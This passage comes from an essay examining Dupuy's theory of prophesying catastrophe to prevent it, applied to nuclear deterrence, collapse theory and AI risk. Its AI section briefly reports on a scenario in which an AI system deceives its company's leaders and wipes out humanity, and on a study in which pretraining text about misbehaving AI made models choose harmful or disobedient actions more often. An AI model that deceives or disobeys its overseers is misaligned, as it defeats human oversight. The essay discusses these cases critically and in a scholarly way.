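Some strategists answered with "existential deterrence", the idea that the weapons deter simply by existing, whatever anyone threatens or intends. *Mad Made World*, a 2017 essay that the editors of *Inference* adapted from Dupuy's French, quotes the philosopher David Lewis: "You don't tangle with tigers." It also quotes Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, who wrote in 1973 that deterrence works well partly because of a "lurking fear" that it may fail in some great crisis. Brodie came very close to Dupuy's ε without needing a new theory of time.

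Dupuy thinks that existential deterrence amounts to treating mutual destruction as a fate that leaders must not provoke. In *Faut-il critiquer le principe de précaution ?* (2010), he recognizes that the paradox remains in a different form. If destruction really were humanity's fate, the attempt to avoid it would already have failed. He again turns to the accident for a solution, arguing that fate needs an accident to come about and that an accident, unlike fate, may not happen.

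Several such accidents nearly happened during the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, told the film-maker Errol Morris that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not end in nuclear war because "we lucked out". Dupuy reports him as saying that the world came within inches of destruction twenty or thirty times. In Morris's film, however, McNamara counts three close calls with the Soviet Union during his seven years in office, so the higher figure may be Dupuy's own.

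McNamara concluded that luck, not deterrence, had saved the world. Dupuy draws almost the opposite conclusion from the close calls. In 2010 he argued that they gave the threat its power, and in 2020 he suggested that they had protected leaders from complacency and from believing that the worst would never happen. On his view, humanity should stay neither too close to the abyss nor too far from it. *Diabolical Diagramming* reports an objection by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas that people might fear a catastrophe enough only if they had already lived through a severe one. Near misses would help with this objection, because they frighten people without a catastrophe occurring.

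But a near miss can do this only if someone in power hears about it. The Cuban crisis fits Dupuy's account well. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Other incidents fit it badly because they stayed secret. During the same crisis, officers on a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and the public learned of the torpedo only decades later. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. His story came out in the 1990s. These two incidents could have done little at the time to cure American leaders of complacency.

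Petrov's case is also awkward for Dupuy because Dupuy writes in the 2023 introduction that, in the nuclear age, it is necessary to treat every early-warning alert as though it were true. He presumably wants leaders to be vigilant, since he says people must assume the worst in order to prevent it. But an officer in Petrov's position who followed Dupuy's rule literally might have helped start a war.

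Dupuy says that the near misses count both for and against deterrence. If so, it is hard to say what evidence short of a war would count against deterrence. In the 2010 essay, he mocks people who credit deterrence with the long peace by telling a joke about a man who throws powder out of a train window to keep elephants away. When someone tells the man there are no elephants, he says this proves the powder works. The same objection applies equally to the claim that near misses kept the peace.

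Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear weapons, made a blunter objection in a letter to *Inference* (2018). He wrote that deterrence works reasonably well but would have to work perfectly, and that nothing that depends on human beings does. Dupuy replied that Wilson had misread him. Dupuy said he had spent much of his life criticising the idea that people choose rationally and opposing French nuclear policy, and that his defence of deterrence relied on fate and accident, not on cost-benefit analysis. This clears him of the charge that he assumes rational leaders, but it doesn't answer Wilson's main point, because the accident his defence relies on is the same human fallibility that Wilson objects to.

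Dupuy does not recommend deterrence. Moralists usually argue about whether a government may threaten a massacre to avoid one, and defenders of the threat point out that a threat is not a killing. Dupuy thinks this defence fails in projected time, where the potential and the actual coincide. In his view, a state with the means to kill a billion people has "already, as it were, killed them", so he calls the mere possession of nuclear weapons an abomination. This is a strange result for a theory of prevention, because it leaves little moral difference between a war people avoid and one they fight.

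### A small risk every year

If ε is a yearly probability, it has to be very small. With a constant risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century without the catastrophe is about 37 percent, so deterrence would probably fail within that time. In a letter to *Inference* (2018), Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Stanford, made a similar calculation using a risk of one in 500 a year. Over the ninety years that a child born today might live, that risk adds up to nearly one in six, the odds in Russian roulette. Dupuy replied that he gratefully accepted Hellman's points, although he rejects the use of probability on which this one depends.

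Any constant risk, however small, leads to catastrophe if people run it for long enough. To have a good chance of escaping, they must keep reducing it. If the risk began at 1 percent a year and halved every ten years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be about 86 percent. Dupuy's theory requires that ε never reach zero, but it contains no reason why ε should shrink. In 2010 he wrote that fate might forget humanity for a very long time, though not an infinite one, but in 2023 he wrote that it may be possible to postpone the catastrophe forever.

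In the 2010 essay, Dupuy borrows a parable about long escapes from disaster from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor sets out in fog on a body of water that may be a pond, a lake or an ocean. The longer he sails without seeing the far shore, the larger the water probably is, so the more days he should expect to have left. He is therefore most confident just before the shore appears. Dupuy concludes that people with good reasons for optimism should be especially on their guard. That is a sensible reading of more than eighty years without nuclear war, and the argument relies on probability throughout.

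### Announcing the escape

By 2020 Dupuy had changed what the prophet should announce. He now asked whether a prophet could lead people to avoid the catastrophe by announcing a future in which they avoid it. Such a prophecy would be self-fulfilling rather than self-defeating.

Announcing only safety would not work. Dupuy quotes the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that people who are certain of war help bring it about, and that people who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. The prophet therefore has to announce the escape while keeping the catastrophe visible in the announcement, like a watermark.

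Dupuy's model is the minority report, the dissenting opinion that a divided court such as the US Supreme Court publishes along with the ruling it contradicts. He takes the name from Philip K. Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report", in which three clairvoyants foresee crimes for the police and sometimes disagree two to one. Dupuy is mainly interested in the title, but the plot is even closer to his problem. In it, the clairvoyants disagree because each has allowed for a different announcement. The first foresees that the police commissioner will commit a murder. The second takes account of the commissioner having read that forecast, and foresees that he will not kill. The third takes account of the second forecast, and foresees that he will kill after all.

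The new version is an improvement because a forecast that the catastrophe will be avoided can be a fixed point, unlike a forecast of the catastrophe itself. The town by the dam now hears that it will lower the water and the dam will hold, though events could easily have gone otherwise. But Dupuy says that the prophet chooses his forecast by working out how people will react and then presents it as fate, and that the method works better if they don't know this. Dupuy prefers a more democratic arrangement in which the group makes the forecast about itself and agrees to treat it as fixed, while knowing that the future depends on what it does. This removes the deceit, but it also makes the forecast look very much like a plan, because people adopt it by agreement.

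### True now, false later

*Diabolical Diagramming* reconstructs an earlier version of the theory from Dupuy's books and papers up to 2018. Shores describes three moments. People speak at the first, the catastrophe happens at an unspecified second, and the third, which is the fixed point, comes after it. At the first moment, people say that the catastrophe will necessarily have taken place by the third. Since Dupuy ties the truth of such statements to the time when people make them, this one can be true when they say it, stay true for almost the whole period, and become false at the third moment if they reach it without a catastrophe.

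This avoids a formal contradiction. It also gives Jonah an odd defence, because he could say on the forty-first day that his prophecy had been true until the day before. A listener who understood the rule would know from the start that a true prophecy did not guarantee the event, and might be no more frightened by it than by a conditional warning.

Shores also offers a simpler "toy" version, in which the catastrophe is certain to come but has no date, and people can always put it off a little longer. According to Shores, Dupuy objects to this version because the catastrophe would be both fated and avoided, and because people might give up. Yet Dupuy's own remarks about postponing the catastrophe forever sound very much like it. An essay in The Philosophical Salon also reads him this way and treats the catastrophe itself as the fixed point, which Dupuy had ruled out in 2005. The difficulty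 with the toy version is that its prophecy is true only if the catastrophe eventually happens, so putting it off forever would make the prophecy false.

In an endnote, Shores lists questions that Dupuy leaves open. One is whether people start a new loop with a new prediction when the third moment arrives and nothing has happened. If they do this repeatedly, the record of predicted and actual futures begins to look like the branching tree that Dupuy wanted to replace. If the date was never fixed, it is unclear why Dupuy needs the future perfect. Shores also asks why people who fully accepted projected time could not fix on a future without the catastrophe, since they would then be able to do only what leads to that future. Dupuy's 2020 version comes close to this. But he keeps the catastrophe in the forecast so that people will not grow careless, and if the safe future were really fixed, their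 carelessness could not endanger it.

The 2020 announcement is much the same as the forecast of 2.4 percent. In both, the catastrophe will probably not happen, partly because people take seriously the small chance that it will. A forecaster can say this truthfully in ordinary time. This solves the logical paradox without projected time, but the prophet has to stop announcing doom. Dupuy also wanted projected time to make people believe in the catastrophe. He offers no psychological experiment to test whether they would take an accident "inscribed" in a fixed future more seriously than a risk of 2.4 percent.

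## Warnings of collapse and of AI catastrophe, 2015 to 2026

In the 2010s some French ecological writers began to announce a catastrophe as a settled fact, and said they were continuing Dupuy's work. Pablo Servigne, an agronomist, and Raphaël Stevens named the movement collapsology in *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* (2015). They defined collapse as a process that leaves most people unable to get water, food, housing, clothing and energy at a reasonable cost through legally regulated services. Dupuy thought their cause was just but that they argued for it badly.

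### Certain or necessary

Servigne and Stevens accept Jonas's view of the prophecy of doom and go further. In passages that Gillouard quotes, they write that thirty-five years after Jonas the catastrophe will be very hard to avoid, and that people can only soften some of its effects. They call collapse certain and say that this is why it is not tragic, because admitting it lets people keep the consequences from being catastrophic. Their position is coherent because it treats the collapse as fixed and only the damage as open. Anders's carpenter holds the same position, since his ark will not stop the flood, so on this point the collapse theorists are closer to the parable than Dupuy is.

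Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister, was gloomier and more precise. In *Devant l'effondrement* (2019), he called the collapse of globalised society possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030, give or take a few years. He thought that even powerful people could now change its course only marginally. His forecast can be checked because he gave dates. Globalised society was still working at the end of 2026, but that doesn't refute him yet.

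In 2020 Dupuy replied that such announcements make people less likely to act, as Jaspers had said of certainty about war. Optimists have the same effect, but their forecast then fails, while the collapse theorists' forecast comes true partly because they made it. Dupuy also accused the collapse theorists of overlooking their influence and adding to the panic when they could be helping people escape.

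In a footnote, Dupuy complains that they confuse certainty with necessity. They credit him with the idea that people are most likely to avoid a catastrophe if they are certain it will happen, which he calls an absurdity. A person is certain of something when she has no doubt about it, whereas an event is necessary if it cannot fail to happen. In July 1914 Bergson was not certain that there would be a war, but on Dupuy's account, once the war had begun, it had always been necessary. So people can believe that the future is necessary and still doubt what it contains, and this doubt leaves them a reason to act.

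The distinction is sound but hard for an audience to follow. A listener who believes that collapse is inevitable will also be certain of it, unless the prophet tells her that the inevitable future is itself indeterminate, which is hard to convey in a slogan. Dupuy also contributed to the confusion by subtitling his 2002 book *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("when the impossible is certain").

The philosopher Catherine Larrère made another criticism of the collapse theorists in an interview published by the Brazilian institute IHU Unisinos (2020). They say they derive the certainty of collapse from the theory of complex systems, but she argued that complex systems are by definition unpredictable.

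Certainty of collapse may not always stop people from acting. Gillouard points to the philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted in 1934 that modern society would break down and went on working against oppression until she died. Her example is weak evidence about other people, but Gillouard also criticizes the collapse theorists for encouraging the wrong action. People who expect collapse in the near future prepare themselves, their families and small communities, and treat today's droughts and extinctions as signs of the real disaster to come. Some also hope that collapse will make a fairer society possible, which gives them a reason to wait for it.

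The psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel imagined a darker response in *Le Mal qui vient* (2018). He supposed that the last human being is closer to us in time than Columbus is. If the rich and powerful were sure of this, they might decide to enjoy what was left and speed up the destruction, and others might then fight them. Gillouard thinks the others might just as easily give up or join in.

### Who would join the forecast

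*Diabolical Diagramming* quotes Dupuy's admission that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action". Pelopidas (2008) raised this as an objection in *De l’incrédulité à l’action*. As Shores reports the objection, Dupuy never translates his ideas into politics, and people who see how hard they would be to carry out may do nothing and hope for luck, which would worsen the inaction the theory was meant to cure.

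Shores adds that projected time works only if people coordinate on the same future, and doubts that those who profit from fossil fuels would join in, since they may not share the danger equally. Shores retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men had asked to talk about the future of technology. One was building a bunker, and they spent an hour discussing how to control their guards once money had lost its value. Shores recommends a branching future instead, an idea from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, because people facing a stronger opponent need to think the outcome is still open. This is the opposite of Dupuy's view of what motivates people, and Shores offers no more evidence for it than Dupuy does for his.

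Gillouard also doubts that the theory suits climate change at all. Dupuy built it around an accident that people must keep putting off, as in nuclear deterrence. Millions of people warm the climate through their ordinary business rather than through an accident, so they have no single error to watch for.

An older worry concerns honesty. Dupuy calls the lone prophet's method a ruse, and it works better on listeners who don't see through it. He asks who will think of suspecting the prophet if the result is good. That lack of suspicion is the problem, because listeners could not tell a well-meaning prophet from one with worse aims, or from one who had miscalculated and been lucky.

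Critics have attacked scientists for much smaller admissions. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that researchers who wanted public support had to offer scary scenarios, and that each had to find a balance between "being effective and being honest". He added that he hoped this meant being both. Critics quoted his remarks for decades, often leaving out that hope.

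Dupuy answers that a group can knowingly set its own forecast, which resolves the honesty objection but not Shores's. Firms followed the French Plan because each expected to gain by doing so. But an agreement to leave oil in the ground is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because each producer gains by pumping while the others hold back.

### The Doomsday Clock

In *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, Defilippi (2021) proposes the Doomsday Clock as a successful case of enlightened catastrophism. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for the June 1947 cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that scientists from the American atomic bomb project had helped to found. Midnight stood for the end of civilisation, and she set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right. The *Bulletin* later began to explain each move. It put the Clock at two minutes to midnight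 in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, at seventeen minutes in 1991, and at 85 seconds in January 2026.

Defilippi sees three links between the Doomsday Clock and Dupuy's thought. The Clock turns scattered knowledge about weapons and climate into something people can feel. It uses fear for a rational purpose, which the *Bulletin*'s co-founder Eugene Rabinowitch described as to "frighten men into rationality". It also makes people look at the present from the standpoint of the end.

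But the hands of the Doomsday Clock can also move back, and one of the *Bulletin*'s slogans was "Turn Back the Clock". If people can make a catastrophe more distant by signing a treaty, the future is open, so the Clock looks more like a conditional warning than a fixed fate. Its success is also mostly fame. Defilippi shows that others copied it, as when artists in Manhattan put up a climate countdown in 2020, but leaves its cultural and media impact for others to study. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Clock stood fairly far from midnight, at seven minutes, and the *Bulletin* did not move it. Defilippi also warns that governments could use a permanent countdown to justify sacrificing liberties to survival.

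### From nanotechnology to AI

Dupuy came closest to today's arguments about AI in his 2005 paper with Alexei Grinbaum on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. They worried less about tiny machines than about an ambition they traced to the mathematician John von Neumann, who suggested in 1948 that the simplest description of a very complex behaviour may be the structure that produces it. Engineers would then have to build a thing to find out what it did. Dupuy and Grinbaum predicted that future engineers would consider it a success when their creations surprised them, and that people would lose control of those creations "by design".

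Dupuy and Grinbaum's remedy was "ongoing normative assessment", which they call a practice rather than a principle. Everyone from a single research group to society as a whole would keep asking what future they were heading for, and would revise both the forecast and the standards by which they judged it. They would work with both a hopeful picture of the future, like the French Plan's, and a catastrophic one. The proposal is rather thin, since Dupuy and Grinbaum do not say who would decide that a line of research must stop, or on what evidence.

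In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy lists nanobiotechnology, synthetic biology and human gene editing among the technologies that may escape their inventors' control. Applying his theory of catastrophe to AI is a fairly natural interpretation, but it does not establish his own position on AI.

Dupuy and Grinbaum distinguish three ways of anticipating the future. A forecaster treats society like a physical system that forecasts do not affect. A scenario writer describes several futures that people can choose from. A prophet looks for the one future that will still happen after he announces it.

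The best-known recent warnings about AI are not prophecies in this sense. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. They want governments to stop anyone from building it. The title begins with "if", so the warning is conditional, and Dupuy would class it with the traffic service. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario that follows an imaginary AI company month by month until its leaders find evidence that their system is deceiving them. The story then splits into two branches, like a decision tree. In one ending they race on and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other they slow down and survive.

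Yudkowsky came much closer to the collapse theorists in a 2022 essay on "death with dignity", published on April Fools' Day but apparently serious. He put humanity's chance of survival close to zero but still urged people to work on improving it. He also told them not to assume something just because their plans required it. That advice is hard to reconcile with Dupuy's metaphysics, which he recommends as useful rather than true.

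Gillouard's objection about gradual harm also applies to some AI warnings, because the catastrophe they describe has no accident to postpone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government bit by bit as AI replaces them, without any machine seizing power.

*Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a November 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the good behaviour of present models because they expect the danger to come from much stronger ones. On that view, it is hard to see what anyone could observe beforehand that would count against the theory. The three critics run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have an interest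 in the answer, but their objection deserves a reply on its merits.

One reply is that the book's claim could easily turn out false. It would be false if someone built superintelligence with present methods and people survived, but nobody should want to run that test if there is a fair chance that the claim is true. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. But people can make that prediction because they have seen ice melt many times. Warners who cannot point to past cases ought to say which results in the next few years would make them less worried. *AI 2027* does better here because its dated predictions about AI capabilities can be checked long before the end of its story.

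### What the warnings have done

Warnings about AI may have helped bring about what they warned against. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", AGI being AI that can do most of what people can. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this to Yudkowsky, who wanted the work stopped, but he had given a similar reason privately in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later released in a lawsuit. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

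This is a better example of projected time than any of the warnings. Altman treated the arrival of powerful AI as fixed, reacted by starting a laboratory, and so helped to bring it about. Other founders and investors reasoned similarly. As with the French Plan, they shared a picture of the future and each had good reason to expect the others to go ahead, but this time many of them called that future dangerous. Nobody can say how much later the technology would have come if they had all stayed out.

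The conduct of AI companies also counts against Dupuy's diagnosis that disbelief is the main obstacle to preventing catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their companies then went on building larger models. The signatories may not have believed the statement, but a company that does believe it can still see a reason to continue if it expects its rivals to continue regardless.

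Public concern has grown all the same. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026). Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to a November 2026 article in *Reason* magazine. It has not become law. The poll is some evidence against the idea that people cannot take an unprecedented catastrophe seriously, although telling a pollster that one is concerned requires no sacrifice. The poll also does not show that warnings caused the concern, since people have also seen what AI products can do.

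Warnings about AI can affect AI itself in a way that Dupuy did not have to consider, because developers train language models on text that includes the warnings. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this effect in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on data containing different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. They gave the models scenarios and counted how often each chose a harmful or disobedient action. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training to make the models helpful and safe reduced these differences but did not remove them.

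So a prophecy about AI can be slightly self-fulfilling even if no person acts on it. The result gives little reason to stop publishing warnings, because developers can filter training data or add the examples of good behavior that had such a large effect.

### Whether messages of doom move people

*Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment, which tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented the effects of climate change in a deliberately gloomy style. Others included writing a letter to a child of the future and reading about the scientific consensus. A control group read an unrelated text. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking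 task that got real trees planted.

The gloomy message increased sharing the most, by about 12 percent. Other interventions did best on belief and policy support, but their effects were small, at 2.3 and 2.6 percent. None of the eleven interventions got people to do more of the tedious task, and the gloomy message got them to do less. Some of that may have been tiredness, since people in the treatment groups had already done more work. Even so, while the results fit Dupuy's complaint that information alone does little, they are also discouraging for anyone who hopes that frightening people will get them to make an effort.

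Appeals to fear have worked better in other fields. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, many of them about health. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, a modest effect. They worked better when they also described what people could do about the danger.

Dupuy borrowed Fleming's principle that people recognise a risk only as far as they think solutions exist. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested a very similar idea in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They gave American Republicans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, paired with different remedies. Only 22 percent accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was the free market. A warner who wants people to believe in a danger may do better to propose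 a different remedy than to change the metaphysics behind the warning.

Dupuy and Grinbaum rely on a different experiment, by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds ten red balls and ten black ones, and another holds twenty red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who can bet on either colour usually prefer the first urn, although their chance of winning is no worse with the second. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that people dislike acting without information and would rather do nothing when they face an unprecedented event. But a dislike of unknown odds could just as well lead people to refuse a new technology, and with AI, doing nothing might mean not building it.

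There is less evidence about messages on AI. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more throughout. A few headlines about a possible disaster were enough to raise concern, which counts against Dupuy's claim that people will not fear a catastrophe while it remains one possibility among several. However, the experiments measured what people said, and the climate experiment shows that this may reveal little about what they will do.

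None of these experiments compares a catastrophe announced as fixed with the same catastrophe announced as avoidable. To test Dupuy's main claim, researchers would have to tell one group that the disaster will happen, a second that it will happen unless people act, and a third, following his 2020 version of the claim, that people will narrowly escape it, and then ask each group to do something that takes effort.
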